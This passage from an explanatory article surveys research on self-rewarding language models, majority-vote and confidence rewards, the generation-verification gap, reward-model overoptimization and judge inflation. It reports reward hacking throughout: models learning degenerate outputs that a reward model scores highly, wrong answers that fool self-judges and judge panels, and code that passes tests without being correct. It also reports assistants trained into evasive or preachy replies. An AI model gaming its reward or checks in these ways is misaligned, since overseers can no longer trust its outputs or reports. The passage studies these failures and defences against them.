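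When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it assigned nearly 100% probability to every choice it made, and the trained assistant then gave more extreme responses. Keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60% produced better results.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was only slightly less helpful. But the comparison probably favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The human labels used to train the other assistant came from an earlier period, when workers had often rewarded evasion. Too much training also made the new assistant preachy, and it told people who made harmful requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

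People still wrote the principles and made the 135,296 comparisons that taught the preference model what counts as helpful. The method worked because the model could already recognise harm that it did not avoid when answering. People can recognise that harm too, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether self-generated feedback can take a model past human level.

### Self-rewarding models: one model answers and judges

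Constitutional AI's preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a superhuman system will need superhuman feedback, so the judge should improve along with the model it trains. They used a single model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, for both jobs:

1. The model learns from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The scores in these examples agree with human rankings.
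2. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
3. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores each of them from 0 to 5. It does the scoring three times and takes the average.
4. Training makes the answer with the highest score more likely relative to the one with the lowest. The method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.
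5. The improved model repeats steps 3 and 4 on more prompts.

| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
| With the scoring examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became better at judging even though the later rounds contained no new scoring examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because judging is a form of instruction following, which the model was getting better at. But those two rounds added only 3 percentage points of agreement with humans, compared with 13.6 from the examples based on human rankings.

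The answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to score longer answers higher. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and also preferred the later versions. GPT-4's preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though people can favour long answers too.

The model improved least at mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

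They stopped there and expected the gains to level off eventually. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four rounds of a variant of the method, starting from the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores after each round on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 points.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also produce a reward without judging its own answers. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on test questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question repeatedly, and its most common answer is treated as correct, as with R-Zero's solver. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

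A simple example shows what this training can achieve. Suppose the right answer is the most common one for 60% of questions, where the model gives it half the time. For the other 40%, some wrong answer is more common, and the model is right only 20% of the time. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, the results are:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
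|---|---|---|
| Right answer most common (60% of questions) | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong answer most common (40% of questions) | 20% | 0% |
| All questions | 38% | 60% |

Training raises the accuracy of a single attempt from 38% to 60%, but a majority vote among the original model's answers would already have scored 60%. To do better, the model would need practice on some questions to change which answer it gives most often to others.

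The case in the second row is the main danger, as it was for R-Zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an external tool before counting the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that on complex reasoning problems the right answer is especially likely to be in the minority, in which case a vote discards it.

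The vote can also pick the wrong answer by chance. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among five attempts will pick the wrong answer 41% of the time, and a vote among 101 attempts about 16% of the time. More attempts reduce this error only if the right answer is the more common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of sampling error and notes that researchers have lacked a formal account of when labels chosen by majority vote are reliable.

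If a model is rewarded when its attempts at a question agree, it could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Yang and colleagues cite research in which majority-vote training helped at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. Some newer methods ignore votes without a clear winner, or require agreement across related versions of a question. These precautions make collapse less likely, but the reward still depends on what the model already tends to answer.

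### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, another method from 2025, rewards a model for being certain. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal and averages the result over the whole answer:

reward = average over tokens of KL(equal probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With a vocabulary of only four words, the reward for one step would be:

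| Model's probabilities | Reward |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |

The formula doesn't depend on which word is correct, so a model gets the same reward for being 97% sure of the wrong word as for being 97% sure of the right one. Rewarding confidence can therefore help only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Yang and colleagues add that the model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability. They think related methods achieved their reported gains in mathematics and code by bringing out abilities the model already had. Training for too long can make a model overconfident, and it may start to reason less well and leave out the words that connect its steps.

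### The generation-verification gap

These methods all depend on the model knowing something about its answers that it doesn't fully use when writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the **generation-verification gap**. In the simplest case, where the judge either accepts or rejects each answer, it is:

gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

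Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and is right 30% of the time. The same model then judges each answer, accepting 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones:

- It accepts 270 of the 300 right answers.
- It accepts 140 of the 700 wrong answers.
- Of the 410 accepted answers, 270 are right, which is **66%**.

The gap is 36 percentage points. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers exactly, it will be right 66% of the time. In a second round with the same acceptance rates, 90% of the accepted answers will be right.

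Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the rates never changed, the model would approach perfect accuracy with no outside help, even though its judge accepts one in five wrong answers.

The rates would stay the same if the judge's mistakes were random, but a judge may make the same mistake every time. Suppose 560 of the 700 wrong answers contain an obvious slip that the judge always catches, and the other 140 contain a plausible error that it always misses. After one round of training, every wrong answer the model gives will contain the plausible error. If the judge also continues to accept the kinds of right answer it accepted before, it will accept everything, and the gap will be zero.

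| Judge's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random each time | 30% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| The same each time | 30% | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The first round looks the same whether or not later rounds will help, so a large early gain doesn't show that the next round will help. The model and its judge also share parameters and training data, so the judge is likely to repeat the model's mistakes. If the model has learned a false formula, it may use the formula in its answers and then score them highly for using it.

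### How large is the gap in practice?

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of base models, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The gaps were much smaller than in the example. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, three ways of judging gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points, presumably because their errors only partly overlapped.

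The smallest models mostly had no positive gap. In larger models, given a suitable way of judging, the gap, adjusted for each model's room to improve, grew with pretraining compute. When different models did the writing and judging, stronger judges widened the gap, and stronger writers narrowed it because their mistakes were harder to detect.

Repeating the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not keep improving for noticeably longer than smaller ones. In the first round, the accuracy of two models rose by more than the gap could explain, because they had learned to write answers in the required format, which raised their scores without improving their reasoning.

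The models' answers also became less varied. With repeated training, the models solved more problems when they had only a few attempts at each, but fewer when they had many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may have failed to recognise rare correct answers, so that training gradually removed them and left the models giving wrong answers to some questions.

### What happens without a filter?

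If a model trains on everything it writes, with no judge at all, it can get steadily worse. Researchers call this **model collapse**.

If a model trains in rounds, each time copying the exact frequencies of 100 of its own answers to one question, an answer it gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing among the 100. If it doesn't appear, the model stops giving it, and no later round can bring it back. Over time, other answers disappear in the same way until only one is left.

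This copying does not favour right answers over wrong ones. If the model starts out right 30% of the time, its expected accuracy stays at 30% in every round. In any single run, accuracy drifts up or down by chance, and the answer the model ends with has a 30% chance of being right. Real models don't copy their answers this exactly, but they can lose rare answers in the same way.

A filter changes this by favouring some answers over others, though even a good filter reduces variety. The judge in the earlier example multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5 in the first round, which easily outweighs the drift. Song and colleagues cite research in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse. An unreliable filter can be worse than none, because it may consistently favour a wrong answer that might have disappeared by chance without it.

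### The sharpening account

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed an explanation for how a model can improve without outside feedback. They called it sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model can already produce and rates highly. In their analysis, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it gives to the complete answer.

A model can give a complete answer a high probability and still fail to produce it. Suppose an answer has two words, and the model gives A a 60% probability of being the first word and B a 40% probability. After A, six second words are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 10%. After B, only one second word is possible, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. It is the most likely answer, but a model that picks the most likely word at each step will start with A and never reach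 it.

The model can find the better answer by writing several, comparing their total probabilities and keeping the most probable one. Training on that answer teaches the model to give it straight away. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, the model does the extra computation once and benefits from it every time it answers.

Training on filtered answers works only if the best answer appears among the samples. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find it. Song and colleagues report that Huang's group proved this method is the best possible when the samples cover good answers well enough.

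Sharpening makes a model favour complete answers it was already likely to give, so it can only improve accuracy if the most likely answers are usually right. That condition is probably only partly true, because power sampling, which favours the same kind of answers, recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

### What do the mathematical guarantees cover?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the original sharpening analysis from a single round to repeated rounds. Its reward is also based on the probability of the complete answer (it uses the logarithm), so its proofs do not cover a judge that gives a score out of five, as in Yuan's experiment.

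The paper defines a number, κ, as the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, so a less confident model has a larger κ. If that probability is 50% for every prompt, κ is 2, and if it is 1%, κ is 100. The paper proves that when κ is about as large as the number of training examples, on some problems no method can reliably make the model confident in one round.

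Their main result covers *T* rounds with *n* examples in each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance that the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about:

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the initial value of κ, and *c* is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer for any prompt in any round. The margin, γ, is the top answer's smallest lead over the second, measured in logarithms.

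Because of the factor 1/√n, quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. The effect of a poor start is in the second term in the brackets, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues present this shrinkage as the reason repeated self-rewarding works.

But those extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Because *c* is defined over every round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. The guarantee is therefore a much stronger reason to use more examples than to repeat the process.

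The proof also assumes that the training can represent the ideal updated model, and that *c* and γ stay above zero. Fu and colleagues apply the result to a simplified kind of model and say that extending it to transformers, the networks behind current language models, remains difficult.

Most importantly, the theorem guarantees that the model will be confident, not that it will be correct. Suppose a model's most likely answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. Training that makes it say Sydney every time would satisfy the guarantee. Fu and colleagues recognise this when they write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

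### Can a closed loop add information?

Song and colleagues argue that a model can't improve indefinitely if nothing new enters the process. A stronger objection is that such a model can't learn anything at all, because it produced everything it trains on.

Information theory partly supports the objection. Suppose someone hides a coin under a cup, and a model has to say which side is up. If the model trains only on its own outputs, then:

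information about the coin after training ≤ information about the coin before training

This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Training on majority votes could make the model certain that the coin shows heads, but it would still be right only half the time.

The objection fails for questions whose answers follow from what the model already has. The clues of a sudoku puzzle allow only one solution, so the solution contains no further information in this technical sense, which doesn't account for how hard the solution is to find. The rules of Go similarly determine which moves are best, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by learning only from games it played under those rules.

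Song and colleagues tested both kinds of question, using trivia and small 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles:

| Task and model | Accuracy of all answers | Generation-verification gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | Less than 0.3 points |
| Sudoku, Qwen2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |
| Sudoku, Qwen2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |

Having a model judge its own answers gave almost no benefit on trivia. A model that doesn't know who wrote a song usually can't tell whether a suggested name is right. On sudoku, the large model could check a finished grid much more reliably than it could fill one in, and the answers it accepted were about three times as accurate as its answers overall.

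The smaller model gained nothing from judging its sudoku answers, even though a few lines of code could check them. A model may be unable to recognise a correct answer even when that answer follows from what it knows. Similarly, a simple calculation would have corrected the wrong water pressure in Language Self-Play's submarine design.

Many practical questions need both calculation and observation. An engineer can calculate the load on each part of a bridge, but somebody has to measure how strong the steel is. A model working alone could improve its calculations and notice that two of its beliefs conflict, but if it has the wrong figure for the steel's strength, better calculations will only give a more precise wrong answer. It might also propose a promising drug and design a good trial, but it would still need results from patients to find out whether the drug works.

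## What happens when the reward is only a stand-in for the goal?

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as developers do with chatbots. People would compare pairs of Go positions and choose the one they prefer. A reward model would learn to predict their preferences from perhaps 100,000 comparisons. The program would then train to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.

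Karpathy gives two reasons why this would not have produced a superhuman player. First, people's preferences can be misleading, a problem Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Second, and much worse in his view, the reward model will by chance give very high scores to some bad positions unlike any it learned from. Because training pushes the program toward high scores, the program learns to reach these positions, and from then on its score rises without its play improving.

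Karpathy describes the same thing happening to language models, which may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but the language model then learns other bad answers that score well, much as new adversaries kept beating each repaired version of KataGo. Karpathy says developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still thinks the method is useful, because most people can pick the best of several poems about paperclips more easily than they can write one.

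Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly used "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. OpenAI released o1 the following month, and this kind of training has since worked well for mathematics and code with checkable answers. It is still unclear what an objective reward for a joke or a summary would be.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A **proxy reward** correlates with the goal but is not identical to it. **Reward hacking** is gaining reward in ways that do not serve the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a proxy can be optimised before the results get worse.

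One experiment used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. The researchers treated this model's scores as the true reward and used them to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting one, using the KL divergence between them. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

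- **Best-of-n:** true reward = d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** true reward = d(a − b·log d)

*a* describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly the proxy's faults then lower it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The table uses invented values to show the shape of the curves. In it, *a* is 1 for both methods, and *b* is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. A reward of 0 is the starting model's average.

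| d | Answers per question (best-of-n) | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 | 1.23 |
| 8 | – | – | −0.32 |

In this example, picking from 22,000 answers is no better than picking from six, even though the proxy's score is much higher. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), about 2.7. The last two columns do not show which method is better, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same increase in proxy score.

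Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their faults did less damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

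Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the true reward then rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

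### Stopping in time

The simplest defence is to stop training when the true reward is near its peak. Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its starting policy, as is done in GRPO. In Gao's experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, since the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

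To stop in time, developers need to know roughly where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most:

σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the most divergence the developers allow, σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, allowing more divergence does not raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's faults. The logarithm grows slowly, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising *K* by only about 0.7.

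Experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the people. As the number of comparisons, *M*, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, which grows by only 40% over that range. A formula based on log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both formulas imply that extra comparisons soon bring little benefit. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they do not show how the limit behaves during training.

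Another defence is to replace the reward model before the policy exploits it too much. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting training into *k* equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh preferences for each one. Their formula predicts that this would add b·d·log k to the true reward. In the example above, four stages would raise the true reward at d = 4 from 1.23 to 4.00, because each stage would cover only the first part of the curve, where the proxy still tracks the true reward well.

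This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. People also have to compare the latest answers at every stage, which gets harder as the answers approach the limit of what people can judge.

### A judge that accepted 94% when 20% were right

With self-generated feedback, the proxy is often the model's own judgement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains to get its own approval. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The same model judged each answer, and training then favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou kept the correct answers as a check that neither the judge nor the training process could use.

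After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. The judge now accepted 91% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% before.

Training on the judge's approval caused this. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

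Adding other judges helped less than one might expect. Zhou assembled a panel from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. The judges apparently tend to accept the same kinds of mistake. Using the panel's verdict as the reward taught the model to write wrong answers that all three accepted, and the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%.

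These results come from a deliberately restricted setting. Zhou told the model to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy can never be larger than the model's error rate:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model that is usually right leaves little room for such a gap, as the other tests confirmed:

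| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, varied school mathematics, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

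The problem does not always occur, even where it can. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, only three of five training runs developed an inflated acceptance rate. But a system meant to pass human level has to work on problems it usually gets wrong, and the possible gap between reward and goal is largest on those problems.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it evaluates the model's. When told only to recompute the problem, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer had biased the judge towards it.

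Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. Zhou then used this check as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the reward did not become misleading, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. In Zhou's tests, it solved 93% of the problems itself, compared with 20% for the model in the restricted format. On harder programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became slightly less reliable when it had to answer first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, so it can't yet handle essays.

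A judge that accepts only answers matching its own also makes it harder to train a model past human level, because it cannot recognise a good answer it could not have produced. It will reject a correct answer to any problem it gets wrong, including the first correct answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

### When the judge changes during training

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a self-rewarding model's judgement would improve as it trained. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how that judgement can also deteriorate.

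In the main experiments, the researchers trained models to answer safely and used GPT-5's scores as the measure of true quality. They then ran a stress test that changed only the training prompts. After three rounds, the quality of Llama-3.2-3B's answers fell from 88.6% to 39.9% in one version of the test and 32.1% in another. This model was already fragile, since ordinary self-rewarding training with unaltered prompts lowered its score to 45.4%. Larger models were stable until the researchers altered the prompts.

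Zhu and colleagues then looked for the point at which self-rewarding stops helping. They measured how often the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's, and deliberately corrected or corrupted some of the verdicts used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started with an answer quality of 89.9%, the results after three rounds were:

| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in answer quality |
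|---|---|
| Above 84.8%, after corrections | +5.7 points |
| 84.8%, unaltered | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

One judge was right 72% of the time, far more often than chance, but training on its verdicts made the model much worse. The accuracy below which training does harm depends on the model and the task, so 80% is not a general threshold.

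Much of the damage came from changes in the judge. With 72.1% agreement at the start, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the second and third rounds when the judge kept learning, but by 0.1 points when it was frozen after the first round. Bad verdicts make the model worse, and because the model is also the judge, they can make its next verdicts worse too.

A frozen judge cannot improve, so Zhu and colleagues tried slowing changes to the judge instead. Their defence uses 16 sample answers to find which parameter changes would affect the network's verdicts, then halves the part of each training update that would make those changes. This limits the harm from bad verdicts but does not improve the verdicts themselves. In the harsher stress test, the defence raised Llama-3.2-3B's final answer quality from 32.1% to 66.6%, still well below its starting level. For the three stronger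 models, it lowered scores by at most 0.3 points when the prompts were unaltered.

### Can a test suite be a stand-in too?

Checkers are harder to exploit than learned judges, but they also measure only part of what people want. A test suite, for example, runs a program on a limited number of inputs. Suppose a program gives the right output for 90% of possible inputs, and the suite tries ten inputs at random. It will pass all ten 35% of the time. If a model writes 16 different programs with the same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. Reinforcement learning then rewards a faulty program as if it were correct.

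More tests make this much less likely. With 100 random inputs, the same program would pass about three times in 100,000. But random inputs may miss the rare cases that matter most, and a model's errors during training are not random. The model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) cites TRACE, a 2025 method that other researchers use to detect reward hacking in mathematics and code.

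One defence is to keep some tests hidden, as Absolute Zero does when its solver writes a program from examples. Zhou used hidden tests to audit a model's judgement of code. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then chose the one it rated best. The chosen programs passed the hidden tests 29% of the time, barely more than the 27% for a single attempt. But the gap between the share of programs the model accepted and the share that passed grew from 20 percentage points for a single attempt to 59 for the chosen programs.

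Making a larger judge work out its own solution first reduced its gap from 38 points to 23, a smaller improvement than in school mathematics. The hidden tests exposed the problem in both cases, but they can do this only if developers don't also train on them. The tests also gradually become a target if developers keep choosing whichever version of a model scores best on them.

### Right answers without sound reasoning

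An answer key has a different weakness, because it covers only the result and not how the model reached it. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer, and then measured two properties of the written reasoning.

- **Causal importance** is the extent to which the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and checked how much this changed the probability of the final answer. If the probability hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the reasoning.
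- **Sufficiency** is whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. A second model reads the reasoning with and without the question, after a program has removed the stated answer. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

Training generally made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, the model got better at producing the right grid while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

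On many of these puzzles, the model probably did not need to write any reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer immediately, it did about as well as before on tasks where both measures had ended up low. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher on average when the model was trained with reasoning. The models were small, and harder problems may force a model to rely on its written steps.

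Neither measure checks whether every step is valid, so reasoning could score well on both and still contain a mistake. But low scores mean people can't learn much from the model's written reasoning about how it reached its answer. This matters most for a new result, which has no answer key, so people have to judge the argument itself. A proof assistant avoids the problem because it checks each step.

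Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. The first was to have the model imitate a stronger model's explanations before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had been close to zero, imitating 64 explanations raised them to about 0.4 and about 0.65. Using more explanations also tended to improve accuracy.

The second was to add one of the two measures to the reward. This improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same, without any explanations from a stronger model. However, the measure is then a proxy reward that the model could exploit, for instance by repeating the question in its reasoning so that the second model no longer needs the original. To check for this, the researchers removed restatements of the question before measuring sufficiency, and still found an improvement.

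## What happens on tasks with no agreed right answer?

A grid puzzle has a correct solution even if a model reaches it by bad reasoning. Much of what people ask language models for has no solution that everyone would accept. Take three examples:

- **An essay** on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre.
- **Medical advice** for a 55-year-old with high blood pressure.
- **A research plan** for finding a better battery material.

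The comparison with Go produced six questions to ask of any language task. For these three, the answers are mostly discouraging:

| Question | Essay | Medical advice | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software mark it? | No, and good readers disagree | Only in part, from later measurements | Only after the experiments |
| Can the model try a step and see the real result? | Yes, if it can find readers | Slowly, and at a patient's risk | Sometimes in a simulator, otherwise in a laboratory |
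| Do first attempts often succeed? | Usually readable | Usually sensible for common complaints | Often plausible, rarely a discovery |
| Does the model have all the facts? | Most of them | No, it cannot examine the patient | No, the missing facts are the reason for the research |
| Does success depend on what people want? | Almost entirely | Partly | Partly |
| Where do harder problems come from? | Unclear | Rare and complicated cases | Open questions, in endless supply |

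Pretraining has mostly dealt with the third row, since a chatbot can already make a first attempt at any of these tasks that training with a reward could improve. The difficulty is finding the reward. Yang and colleagues observe that such tasks may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Solving one of these separate problems often doesn't solve the others.

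### People disagree about quality

Suppose 60% of readers prefer essay A to essay B. Perhaps A is better and the other 40% made a mistake. In that case, asking more readers will help. If each of 101 readers is right 60% of the time, the majority will pick the better essay about 98% of the time. But perhaps the 40% want something different from an essay, such as more evidence and fewer anecdotes. Then asking more readers only measures the split more precisely. A model trained to win the most votes will always write for the 60%.

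Preferences can also go round in a circle. Imagine three readers who rank three essays:

- Reader 1: A, then B, then C
- Reader 2: B, then C, then A
- Reader 3: C, then A, then B

Suppose three readers compare essays A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward gives each essay a single number, and no three numbers satisfy A > B > C > A. Strategies in a game can form the same kind of cycle, but a stronger player can sometimes beat every strategy in it. With essays, there may be none that most readers prefer to all three. A developer can train the model for one reader's taste or decide whose opinion counts, but either way a person has settled the disagreement before training starts.

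### Results arrive late, or only once

Suppose better advice about blood pressure would cut a patient's risk of a stroke over five years from 5% to 4%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial would need about 6,700 people following each kind of advice for five years to make this one comparison. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got feedback from 4.9 million games in three days.

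GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has a further problem because it compares many answers to the same question. If a model writes 16 treatment plans for a patient, the patient can follow only one, and nobody learns how the other 15 would have turned out. Medical trials get around this by comparing groups of similar people, but they show only which advice works better on average, not which plan was best for a particular patient. Research has a similar problem, because a laboratory that has found a new material cannot test a different search plan as if it didn't already know the result.

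### Nobody can simulate the task exactly

A good simulator would remove most of the delay. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never moved beyond simulation, where each problem is closed and has one precise reward, to the real world, with its many open-ended problems and seemingly ill-defined rewards. MuZero learned its own simulator, but it learned from millions of real games, and researchers can't run a million experiments on patients.

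Small errors in a simulated patient also build up from week to week, and a model trained in the simulator will tend to choose treatments that work better there than in a real body.

This obstacle is much smaller for some tasks than for others. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could get part of its reward from a materials simulator that estimates properties such as tensile strength. An agent looking for a battery material could screen candidates the same way, though someone would still have to make the best ones and test them over a thousand charges.

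### If approval is the goal, what would surpassing people mean?

Approval does not define good medical advice, because a patient can be delighted with advice that shortens their life. Readers' approval does nearly define a good essay, so "past human level" is hard to interpret for essays. It could mean at least three things.

One good standard for surpassing human writers is that readers prefer the model's essays to the best writer's. It fits the definition that Zhang and colleagues used for chess, with the share of readers who approve as the reward. But it makes readers the judges, so the model can only become better at pleasing them, and one way to please readers is to mislead them.

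A model's essays could also be judged by whether readers would prefer them after more thought, perhaps after checking the facts, hearing the other side or waiting a year. This is closer to what most people mean by quality than a first reaction is, but it is slower and more expensive to measure. The two judgments may also disagree. *Moby-Dick* sold badly in 1851 and became a classic some 70 years later, so a reward based on its first readers' reactions would have penalized a book that later readers valued.

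It is not clear what evidence could show that a language model's essays are better by a standard that no reader would ever accept. In Go, a move that every professional dislikes can still win the game, but an essay has nothing that corresponds to winning.

### Rubrics: turning one judgement into many

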